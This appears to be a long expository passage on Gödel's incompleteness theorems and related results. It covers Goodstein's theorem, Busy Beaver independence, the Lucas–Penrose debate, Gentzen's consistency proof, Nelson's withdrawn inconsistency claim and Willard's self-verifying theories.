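Since G is true, we could add it to T as an axiom. The new system, T + G, proves G in one line. But a program can still recognise the axioms of T + G, and the system still contains Q and is consistent if T is sound. The theorem therefore applies to T + G, which has its own Gödel sentence. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a third system, with a third Gödel sentence. A program could add the whole infinite series of Gödel sentences, but a program could then recognise all the axioms, so the resulting system would also be incomplete.

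Each stage of the process adds knowledge, provided the axioms are true. In a comment under his post, Aaronson points out that the hard part is deciding which unproved statements to add, because no algorithm can do this infallibly. For instance, T + ¬G is also consistent, though its new axiom is false. In a model of T + ¬G, some infinite number, like t in Shepherdson's model, passes the arithmetical test for being the code of a proof of G. No ordinary number passes this test, so nobody could write that proof down.

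### Theories that say less

The theorem does not apply to some theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, because their languages cannot describe the runs of arbitrary programs. Presburger arithmetic has a decision method that removes "for every" and "there is" step by step. For example, "there is an x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even". Once we add a sign for "divisible by k" for each fixed number k, every such phrase can be removed, leaving only a calculation. But the language cannot define the set of square numbers, because any set it can define eventually repeats at regular intervals, while the gaps between squares keep growing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory with multiplication but no addition is also complete.

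The theory of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication, yet Alfred Tarski showed in work published in 1948 that it is complete and that a program can decide every statement in its language. He proved the same for Euclidean geometry. The method again removes "for every" and "there is". For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c, the condition taught at school for the equation to have a real solution.

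The reals are easier than the natural numbers, even though they include them, because the language has no way to pick the natural numbers out. A formula about one real number x is true on a finite collection of points and intervals, whereas the natural numbers are infinitely many separate points. The language therefore has "for every real number" but not "for every natural number", and without the latter one cannot define "prime" or state that a program halts after some number of steps.

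### Goodstein's theorem

G and R are artificial sentences, but mathematicians later found more ordinary truths that PA cannot prove. The best known, from a 1944 paper by the logician Reuben Goodstein, concerns sequences of whole numbers.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Each step replaces the base with the next number up (2 with 3, then 3 with 4) and subtracts 1. The result is then written in the new base. The sequence that starts from 3 is short.

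| Base | Number | Written in that base | Raise the base and subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In base 4, the number 3 is smaller than the base, so raising the base no longer changes it and the sequence falls to 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 is much longer. Since 4 is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it also reaches 0, after roughly 3 × 2^402,653,211 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

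The digits show why the sequence has to come down. In base 3, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, so its digits are 2, 2, 2. The next four numbers, written in bases 4, 5, 6 and 7, have the digits 2, 2, 1, then 2, 2, 0, then 2, 1, 5, then 2, 1, 4. The digits change like a counter running backwards. The last digit drops by 1 each time, and when it is already 0, the counter borrows from a digit further left and refills the places to the right. The refills get larger as the base rises, but the counter must eventually reach 0 because the first digit never goes up, and the second goes up only when the first goes down.

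Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. For larger starting numbers, the exponents also contain the base, so the exponents grow too. From 16, which is 2 to the power 2², the next number is 3²⁷ − 1, or 7,625,597,484,986. The general proof replaces the base everywhere with ω, the first infinite ordinal (ordinals continue the counting numbers beyond the finite ones). The sequence from 4 then begins ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Raising the base does not change these expressions, but subtracting 1 always gives a smaller ordinal. Ordinals cannot decrease for ever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

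ZFC can carry out this proof. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the theorem. PA does prove it for each particular starting number, because a claim such as "the sequence from 4 reaches 0" is a true "eventually" statement. For any fixed height, PA can also prove the theorem for all starting numbers whose towers of exponents stay below that height, but it has no single proof that covers every height.

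In 1977, Paris and Leo Harrington had found a truth about colouring that PA cannot prove. It extends a theorem of Frank Ramsey. In the simplest case, Ramsey's theorem says that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. More generally, suppose we colour every pair of numbers from 1 to N with a fixed number of colours. For any size we choose, if N is large enough, there is a set of that size in which all the pairs have the same colour. The same holds for triples and larger groups, and PA can prove all of this.

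Paris and Harrington added the requirement that the set's size be at least its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} qualifies, since it has three members and the smallest is 3, but {4, 8, 20} does not. A large enough N still exists in every case, and ZFC proves this, but PA cannot because the required N grows too quickly.

Nobody knows whether famous open problems are beyond ZFC in the same way. Aaronson mentions the Riemann hypothesis, about where a certain function equals zero, and the question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a "never" statement, and a false "never" statement can always be refuted, so a proof that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis would also prove it true. Aaronson writes that its unprovability might still be discovered if, for example, somebody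 proved it equivalent to Con(ZFC).

### Busy Beavers

The Busy Beaver game gives a precise form to the question of how complicated a program has to be before ZFC cannot settle what it does. Quanta Magazine (2025) traces the game to the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962. It uses Turing machines, simple computers that move along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A machine with n states has n rules for what to write, which way to move and which rule to use next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape full of 0s.

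Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine that has not stopped by then never will. A method for computing every value would therefore solve the halting problem, as the post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains. The values would also settle open questions in mathematics. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes a 4,888-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a later machine that reportedly does the same with 27 states. If the 27-state machine is correct, knowing BB(27) would be enough, in principle, to decide the conjecture.

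The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, and it has a machine-checked proof. According to Feedbagel's research summary *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870*, the proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. S(5) was the first new value in over 40 years. The researchers wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean. The arguments for the last two machines followed within eleven days.

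For six states the value is unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires solving a problem like the halving-and-tripling one. The obstacle is Antihydra, a machine discovered in June 2024 that is equivalent to a very short program. The program starts with the number 8 and a score of 0. At each step it adds 2 to the score if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2 and rounds down. It halts if the score ever drops below 0. The first eight numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, which bring the score to 10. If even and odd numbers keep appearing about equally often, the score will keep rising and the machine will never halt. Nobody has proved that it never halts, and nobody knows whether PA or ZFC can prove it.

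AI has not yet overcome this kind of obstacle. iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that found rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean. It is still unknown whether those machines halt.

ZFC definitely cannot determine whether certain larger machines halt. One such machine lists every proof in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. ZF is consistent exactly when ZFC is. If both are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove this. Such a proof would amount to ZFC proving its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

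In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. By August 2025, Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432. Over eleven days in October 2026, people working partly with ChatGPT and Claude reduced it to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits the 215-state machine to Vladimir Reshetnikov, who completed it on 21 October with a machine-checked proof in Rocq. The 2016 machine has no such proof, and it relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that he has not published in full. Much of the reduction comes from choosing a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The theory used for the 230-state machine appears to have a single axiom scheme, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon.

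It follows that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(215). If ZFC proved that the value was some number b, it could also prove, by following the 215-state machine for b steps, that the machine had not halted by then. ZFC would then prove that the machine never halts, and so prove its own consistency. ZFC does prove the value of BB(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

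A stronger system can settle what the 215-state machine does. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved that ZF is consistent in the type theory behind Lean, adding only the assumption that every statement is either true or false. If one trusts Lean's theory, the machine therefore never halts. But a theory that proves ZF consistent assumes more than ZF does, so this proof would not reassure anyone who doubts ZF.

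### Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

Some philosophers have taken the first theorem to show that people can recognise truths that no machine can. If they were right, people would have a way to check a machine's mathematics that no program could match. J. R. Lucas made the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Suppose someone claims that a certain machine is equivalent to a human mind. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system T. The machine cannot produce T's Gödel sentence, G. But a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true, so the person can do something the machine cannot. Lucas thought this argument worked against any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use physical processes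 that no computer can simulate.

The gap is in the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if T is consistent*. A machine can prove this too, and for systems like PA and ZFC, T itself proves Con(T) → G. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that T is consistent. Most people are confident that PA is consistent, but a machine that searches for proofs in ZFC can prove Con(PA) and with it PA's Gödel sentence.

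Frege's logical system shows that the confidence can be misplaced. Before Russell found the contradiction in it, a follower of Lucas could have used the same reasoning to conclude that the system's Gödel sentence was true. The sentence was false, because it is true only if the system has no proof of it, and the system proved every statement.

Lucas replied that people are not like inconsistent systems, because they do not believe everything and they give up contradictions they notice. That is true, but a program can also be written to withdraw an assumption when it finds a contradiction, and neither people nor programs notice every contradiction. Aaronson similarly comments that human mathematicians are no more absolutely certain of the unproved consistency of formal systems than machines would be.

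The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This hardly shows that other people have mental powers he lacks.

Penrose's later version tries to close the gap. He argues that mathematicians know their most careful reasoning is sound. If they also knew that this reasoning was equivalent to T, they would know that T was sound, and could conclude by equally careful reasoning that G was true. T would then have to prove G, which is impossible. But the argument rules out only the combination of believing that the reasoning is sound and believing that it is equivalent to T. A mathematician could be equivalent to a machine without knowing which one, or could know which one without being entitled to assume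 that it makes no mistakes. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are questions of arithmetic that people can never answer. He believed the first, but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

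## Why a system cannot prove its own consistency

To know that the Gödel sentence of a system T is true, one has to know that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove its own consistency, written Con(T), if T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that T needs slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. PA and ZFC both have enough.

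### The proof inside the system

The first theorem's proof showed that if T is consistent, it has no proof of G. The second theorem depends on T being able to carry out this argument about itself. Gödel only outlined how, at the end of his 1931 paper. Hilbert and Paul Bernays worked out in a 1939 textbook what T has to prove about the provability predicate □, and Martin Löb later simplified their list to three *derivability conditions*:

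- D1: if T proves P, then T proves □P.
- D2: T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: T proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because T can reproduce the work of a proof checker. D2 holds because a proof of "if P then Q" followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of Q when Q is added as the last line, and T can prove this. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, proving D3 for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages.

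Let ⊥ stand for 0 = 1, so that Con(T) is ¬□⊥. T can then prove each of the following lines.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G → ¬□G | the construction of G |
| 2 | G → (□G → ⊥) | line 1, since "not A" amounts to "A leads to a contradiction" |
| 3 | □(G → (□G → ⊥)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □G → □(□G → ⊥) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □G → (□□G → □⊥) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □G → □□G | D3 |
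| 7 | □G → □⊥ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Con(T) → ¬□G | line 7, turned round |
| 9 | Con(T) → G | line 8 and the construction of G |

If T proves Con(T), then by line 9 it also proves G. A system that proves its own Gödel sentence is inconsistent, so if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

T also proves the converse of line 9. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including G, so □⊥ implies □G. By contraposition, ¬□G implies Con(T). Since G is equivalent to ¬□G, G implies Con(T). T therefore proves that the self-referring sentence G is equivalent to Con(T), the statement that no proof in T ends in 0 = 1.

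The same conditions lead to Löb's theorem, which limits how far a machine can rely on its own proofs. Some systems that don't meet one of these conditions can prove a version of their own consistency.

### If a machine did produce such a proof

Suppose a superintelligent machine produced a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, and a correct checker accepted it. The proof would be no reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Chow makes the same point about any system's proof of its own consistency. Gödel's theorem also shows that ZFC proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the right response to the machine's proof would be to stop trusting ZFC.

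A system's proof of its own consistency would give little reason to trust it, so the lack of one matters less than the fact that a weaker system can't supply the proof either. Hilbert wanted to use finitary reasoning that nobody disputed to prove that the theory of infinite sets is consistent. But ZFC proves everything that PA proves. Since ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), neither does PA or any weaker system.

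### Peano arithmetic plus its own inconsistency

¬Con(PA) is the statement that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. If PA is consistent, this statement is false, but adding it to PA as an axiom still gives a consistent system. If adding it led to a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA) by contradiction, which the second theorem rules out.

The new axiom amounts to the claim that a certain program eventually halts. The program goes through all the proofs in PA and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. The enlarged system proves in one line that this program halts, although it actually runs for ever. The system also proves, for each particular number, that the number is not the code of such a proof.

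Every proof from PA's axioms is also a proof from the longer list of axioms, so the enlarged system proves that it is inconsistent. That statement is also false. Since the system's Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency, the system refutes its own Gödel sentence. Gödel's assumption of ω-consistency excludes systems like this one.

PA plus ¬Con(PA) is a more serious counterexample to the slogan that no intelligence can prove a falsehood than Shepherdson's system, which was too weak for Euclid's proof. It can prove everything PA can, including that there are infinitely many primes, so it passes the test in Tegmark's example. Suppose a controller keeps a valve shut until a search finds a contradiction in PA. A machine could give a valid proof in this system that the valve eventually opens, but the valve would stay shut for ever. Nobody could expose the false axiom by deriving a contradiction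 from it, because the system is consistent. Running the search wouldn't expose it either, because an observer could only ever see that the program has not halted yet.

Few people would adopt "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, but a similar false axiom can look harmless. If ZFC is consistent, the 215-state Turing machine from the Busy Beaver research never halts, but ZFC cannot prove that it never halts. One could therefore add the axiom "This small machine halts" to ZFC without causing a contradiction, even though the axiom would be false. Aaronson gives ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) as an example of axioms that are presumably consistent but wrong about which machines halt.

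It is still true that no intelligence can prove a falsehood *from true axioms*. For statements that something never happens, the axioms need only be consistent, so even this strange system can be trusted on them. If it proves that a program never deletes a file, the program will never delete one.

### Using the natural numbers as a model

PA can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that it is consistent has to use something PA lacks. The quickest such proof uses ZFC to show that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, and it is the one Hilbert could not use against his critics. Chow points out that much weaker axioms than ZFC's are enough. But one still has to accept that every formula of arithmetic is either true or false of the natural numbers, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in it. Someone could write down PA's axioms and follow its rules without believing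 that.

PA comes close to giving the same proof. For any fixed n, it can define truth for formulas with at most n quantifiers ("for every" or "there is") and use that definition to prove that no contradiction arises from proofs containing only such formulas. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (Baez, 2011) quotes an account of this by the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson, who had learned it from Simon Kochen. Any contradiction would occur in a proof with some limited number of quantifiers, so together these results cover every case. But PA needs a separate proof for each n, and, as with Goodstein's theorem, no single proof in PA combines them all.

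### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that uses ordinals instead of infinite sets. Ordinals appeared in the proof of Goodstein's theorem as expressions such as ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is called ε₀.

One can work with the ordinals below ε₀ without picturing anything infinite. Chow represents each of them as a finite list whose items are themselves lists, arranged so that no item is larger than the one before it. A list with the items a, b and c stands for ω^a + ω^b + ω^c. With brackets for lists, the notation begins like this:

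| List | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| | 0 |
| (()) | 1 |
| (()()) | 2 |
| ((())) | ω |
| ((())()) | ω + 1 |
| ((())(())) | ω·2 |
| ((()())) | ω² |

A program can easily compare two lists by finding the first place where they differ and comparing the items there. If one list ends before they differ, it is the smaller.

Gentzen used these ordinals to measure proofs. If PA had a proof of 0 = 1, his method would rewrite it step by step, removing the parts that go beyond calculation with particular numbers. For example, the proof might show by induction that every number has a property φ, but later use only φ(3). The method can then replace the induction with three ordinary steps, from φ(0) to φ(1), from φ(1) to φ(2) and from φ(2) to φ(3).

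The new proof may be longer, because it repeats the argument for each step, but its ordinal is smaller. Roughly, the induction contributed a factor of ω, which allowed for any number of repetitions, and the new proof replaces that factor with 3. Other rewriting steps remove detours through "for every" and "there is". These steps can duplicate large parts of the proof, and the ordinals need towers of exponents because detours can be nested.

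If the rewriting ever finished, the result would be a proof of 0 = 1 by calculation alone, which is impossible because correct calculation from true equations does not give 0 = 1. So the rewriting would have to go on for ever, with the ordinals always getting smaller. Gentzen's proof rules this out with the principle that no program can produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀. PA therefore has no proof of 0 = 1.

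The argument for the principle is by induction on how deeply the lists are nested. In a decreasing sequence of lists, the first item never increases. It is less deeply nested than the list that contains it, so if the principle holds for shallower lists, it eventually stops changing. After that, the number of copies of it can only fall, so that number eventually stops changing too. The same reasoning applies to the item after those copies, and so on along the list. These successive items form a decreasing sequence of shallower lists, so there are only finitely many of them, and eventually no part of the list can decrease.

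PA can carry out this argument for any fixed depth of nesting, but each extra level requires induction for a more complicated formula, and no single formula of PA covers every depth. PA cannot prove the whole principle, because it proves that the principle implies Con(PA) and would therefore prove its own consistency. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, adds that PA proves the corresponding principle for every ordinal below ε₀, when the ordinals are written in the standard way, so Gentzen could not have used a smaller ordinal.

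### How much Gentzen's proof assumes

*Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) quotes a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic, that is, of induction up to ω, by using induction up to ε₀. It also gives Georg Kreisel's reply that Peano arithmetic allows induction for any property its language can express, whereas Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ only for properties stated without "for every" or "there is".

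Everything in the proof except the principle about decreasing ordinals can be done in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a system that has no quantifiers and does not refer to infinite sets. PRA plus the principle proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, but it lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas. As Baez and Chow both emphasise, the combined system is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than PA.

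Logicians disagree about whether Hilbert could have accepted the principle. Zach reports that William Tait put the limit of finitary reasoning at ω^ω, far below ε₀, while Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ by finitary means. According to *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021), the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki thought that the certainty of such reasoning depended on each mathematician's psychology.

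### Relative consistency

Another kind of proof, a *relative consistency proof*, avoids the question of what to assume by showing only that if system A is consistent, so is system B. It gives a mechanical way to turn any contradiction in B into a contradiction in A.

Gödel and Gentzen independently found a translation from Peano arithmetic (PA) into Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The translation replaces "P or Q" with "not both not-P and not-Q", and "there is an x with property φ" with "not every x lacks φ". It turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of Heyting arithmetic and leaves 0 = 1 unchanged. So if PA proved 0 = 1, Heyting arithmetic would prove it too, which means that adding the assumption that every statement is true or false cannot introduce an inconsistency.

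In 1938 Gödel proved that if ZF set theory is consistent, then so is ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice. He used the *constructible* sets, which are built in stages through explicit definitions. ZF proves that all the axioms of ZFC hold if "set" means "constructible set", so a contradiction in ZFC would give one in ZF.

Chow describes a result that Harvey Friedman announced in 2015 but did not formally publish. It states that a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) would yield one in a weak base system combined with a familiar theorem of analysis, which says that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.

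Relative consistency says nothing about truth. PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, and it is still wrong about its search program.

### The regress

One can add Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom, but the resulting system, ZFC⁺, does not prove its own consistency. As with the series of Gödel sentences, adding more axioms of this kind never produces a system that does. If ZFC's axioms are true, every system in the series is sound. But someone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt ZFC⁺, so a proof of Con(ZFC) in ZFC⁺ would not change their mind.

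Chow observes that every proof assumes something, so there would be a regress even without Gödel. Gödel showed that this regress cannot lead down to ever weaker systems, as Hilbert had hoped it would. Each consistency proof needs at least one assumption that the system in question cannot prove. Gentzen's proof needs only one, a principle that people can examine on its own, and that is probably the best anyone can do. A superintelligent machine might find a more persuasive principle, but people would still have to decide whether to believe it.

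### Grounds for believing the axioms

The main reason to believe that PA is consistent is that its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers. This reason can convince even someone who doesn't believe that numbers exist in some abstract realm. Solomon Feferman rejected the view that infinite sets exist in such a realm, but he was fully convinced that the natural numbers satisfy PA.

The proofs also support one another, because they rest on different assumptions. Rejecting all of them means giving up other mathematics too. A mathematician who allows only computable objects, for instance, avoids the assumptions behind PA's consistency but also loses standard theorems of analysis. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used far stronger induction than Gentzen's to prove a well-known theorem about networks, and Chow knows of nobody who rejected the theorem for that reason.

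*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) sets out what a person can conclude from accepting different mathematical ideas. Someone who accepts the idea of an arbitrary natural number can conclude that PA's theorems are true and that PA is consistent. Someone who also accepts arbitrary infinite sequences of numbers can conclude that second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, is consistent. If they accept arbitrary functions on those sequences too, they can conclude that the next system up is consistent.

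ZFC is a much stronger system, and the grounds for trusting it are weaker. The usual justification is a picture in which sets form in stages, and each set contains only things from earlier stages. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which led to Russell's contradiction, never forms in this picture because new sets keep appearing at every stage. The picture makes most of ZFC's axioms plausible, and no one has found a contradiction in a century of use. Gentzen-style proofs now cover a substantial part of ZFC, according to *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory*, but not all of it.

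A sceptic could ask only for a proof that PA has no short contradiction, since people will only ever check proofs of limited length. For any n, PA can prove that it has no contradiction shorter than n symbols, and the proof's length grows only as a power of n. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that proofs of the same statements about PA grow much faster in weaker systems. If so, a sceptic who trusts only a weak system would have to check a proof far longer than the contradictions it rules out.

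### Voevodsky and Nelson

Some accomplished mathematicians have doubted even PA. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, raised the possibility of a contradiction in his 2010 lecture *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* In Monroe Eskew's *partial transcript* (2011), Voevodsky complains that ordinary induction cannot show that the decreasing sequences in Gentzen's proof end, so we can only declare it self-evident that they do. Eskew objected that this ignored the existing arguments that they do. Chow can make sense of the complaint only as a demand for a proof in a weaker system. That demand would rule out every consistency proof, so it gives no special reason to doubt PA.

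Nelson went further and tried to find a contradiction. He targeted induction and the definitions by repetition that depend on it. Multiplication is repeated addition, powers are repeated multiplication, and towers of powers are repeated powers. In his notation, a tower of six 2s takes eleven symbols, but the number has more than 10^19,000 digits. Showing that the tower equals an ordinary numeral (0 with some number of S's in front) requires applying the rules a number of times that can itself only be expressed with such towers. In *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015), published after his death, Nelson called this argument circular.

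In September 2011, after twenty-five years of work, Edward Nelson announced that he had proved Peano arithmetic, and even part of primitive recursive arithmetic, inconsistent. His argument used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that prints a given number. Every consistent system has a limit ℓ such that the system never proves, of any particular number, that its shortest program is longer than ℓ. Otherwise a short program could search for such a proof and print the number, which would then have a short program.

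Nelson applied the theorem to restricted versions of a weak system, each with a bound on how complicated proofs could be. Terence Tao, replying to Baez's post about the claim, found the flaw. A program that searches only proofs within a bound has to contain the bound, and some of the bounds in Nelson's argument were too long to fit in a program of length ℓ. A program without a bound would be short enough, but it might find a proof outside the restricted version, so Nelson's contradiction would not follow. Daniel Tausk found the error independently.

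Nelson first defended the argument, then accepted the objection and withdrew his claim on 1 October. In his message *inconsistency of P* (2011), he thanked both men and added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem". He went back to work the next day and by 2013 believed he had repaired the proof, but he left it unfinished. In an afterword to his manuscript *Elements* (2015), Sam Buss and Tao credit his earlier work with influencing bounded arithmetic, the study of systems with severely restricted induction.

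If someone found a contradiction in PA, Chow expects mathematicians would analyse it and move to a system that avoids it. Every safety proof that relied on PA would then need rechecking in the new system, and those that used the faulty induction would fail.

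## Systems that do prove a version of their own consistency

Someone who shares Nelson's doubts about very large numbers might look for a weaker system that proves its own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard built a family of such systems, starting in the 1990s. Other logicians have kept PA and changed the statement it has to prove.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

PA has a sign for multiplication, so x × y is always a number. Willard's theories instead have signs for subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the number they start from. These theories can express "z is the product of x and y" as "z divided by y is exactly x". But they cannot prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that every x and y have a product. Some of them can prove that addition is total.

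Products matter because joining two strings of symbols roughly multiplies their codes. If the codes are decimal numbers, joining 4,271 and 385 gives 4,271,385, which has seven digits, as does their product, 1,644,335. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that two strings can always be joined.

Gödel's argument repeatedly requires joining strings. Derivability condition D2 relies on joining two proofs. The diagonal construction puts a formula's own code into the formula, which roughly doubles the number of digits in the code, even in compact notation, and so amounts to squaring the code. Willard's theories can describe proofs and express their own consistency, but they contain too little arithmetic, even less than Q, to carry out this argument about themselves, so the second theorem does not apply to them.

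Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one line, because it is an axiom. The axiom states that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. Anyone can write such an axiom for any system, but by the second theorem, adding it to PA would produce an inconsistent system. Willard proved that his weaker theories remain consistent with this axiom included, assuming that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

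In the theories that prove addition total, the axiom covers only *tableau* proofs, which break a statement into its parts and cannot use lemmas. Every ordinary proof can be converted into a tableau proof, but the result may be longer by a tower of exponents, and these theories cannot prove that numbers of that size exist. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard reports that the exception disappears if one also assumes that whole-number multiplication is total, but remains if one instead adds a generalised form of floating-point multiplication, the rounded multiplication that computers use.

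These theories lose less mathematics than one might expect. One can add any true "never" statement as an axiom without making the theory inconsistent, including "no run of this program deletes the file" if that is true. The theories lose some statements that for every number there is another number of some kind. They do not prove that every number has a square, or that a program that never halts has a run of every length, since the code of a long run is an enormous number. They also cannot use Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because it needs a common multiple of all the numbers up to n. But theories with total addition can prove this if they take as an axiom the true "never" statement that there is a prime between any number greater than 1 and its double, because they can prove that every number has a double.

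The self-proof adds no reason to trust the theory, because someone could add the same axiom to an inconsistent theory. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is his relative consistency proof, which a person who doubts PA may also doubt.

### Rosser's and Feferman's restatements

PA can also prove that it is consistent if we change what "consistent" means. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a simple example that counts a statement as "provable" if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1. PA can immediately prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. The new definition covers exactly the same statements as the old one if PA is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, it leaves out 0 = 1, the theorem that would have revealed the inconsistency.

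Rosser's work on the first theorem suggests a subtler definition. A *Rosser proof* of P is a proof of P for which no proof of not-P has a smaller code. To show in PA that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof, let k be the code of some proof of 0 ≠ 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k isn't a Rosser proof, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code. Only the numbers up to k remain, and PA can prove that none of them is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 by checking each one.

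*On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) explains that the second theorem holds for every provability predicate that satisfies the three derivability conditions. Rosser's predicate must therefore violate at least one of them. Many inconsistent systems pass the same test, which is the more practical problem. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck makes this point in a message that the logician Sergei Artemov quotes in full in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). An inconsistent system passes whenever its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1, though an ordinary proof checker would still accept the later proof.

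In 1960 Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA). His version lists the axioms in order and counts an axiom only if it and all the axioms before it are consistent together. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that the resulting provability predicate is true of exactly the same statements as the usual one, yet PA proves the corresponding consistency statement.

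The proof considers two cases. If every initial part of the list is consistent, no proof can reach a contradiction, because each proof uses only finitely many axioms. If some initial part is inconsistent, Feferman's list stops just before the first axiom that would introduce an inconsistency, so the axioms it includes are consistent.

Gödel's theorem requires a description of the axioms that lets a program recognise them, and Feferman's description does not meet this requirement. Accepting an axiom under his description requires knowing that a search for a contradiction would never end, so no proof checker could use it. It also would not help someone who suspects that PA's axioms are inconsistent to learn that they would be consistent if the list stopped before a contradiction arose.

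The philosopher Michael Detlefsen used restatements of this kind to question whether Gödel had refuted Hilbert's programme. In a mailing-list discussion (*Forward*, 2019), Chow recalls that Detlefsen's argument relied heavily on Rosser's definition and did not convince him.

### Ruling out short contradictions

Pavel Pudlák uses the ordinary definition of a proof but limits how long the proofs can be. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n symbols or fewer. Any consistent T with enough arithmetic proves Con(T, n) for each particular n, since there are only finitely many strings to check.

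Checking them one by one is hopeless, however. An alphabet of 16 symbols gives 16¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols, which is more than 10¹²⁰. The length of a proof in T that checked them all would grow exponentially with n.

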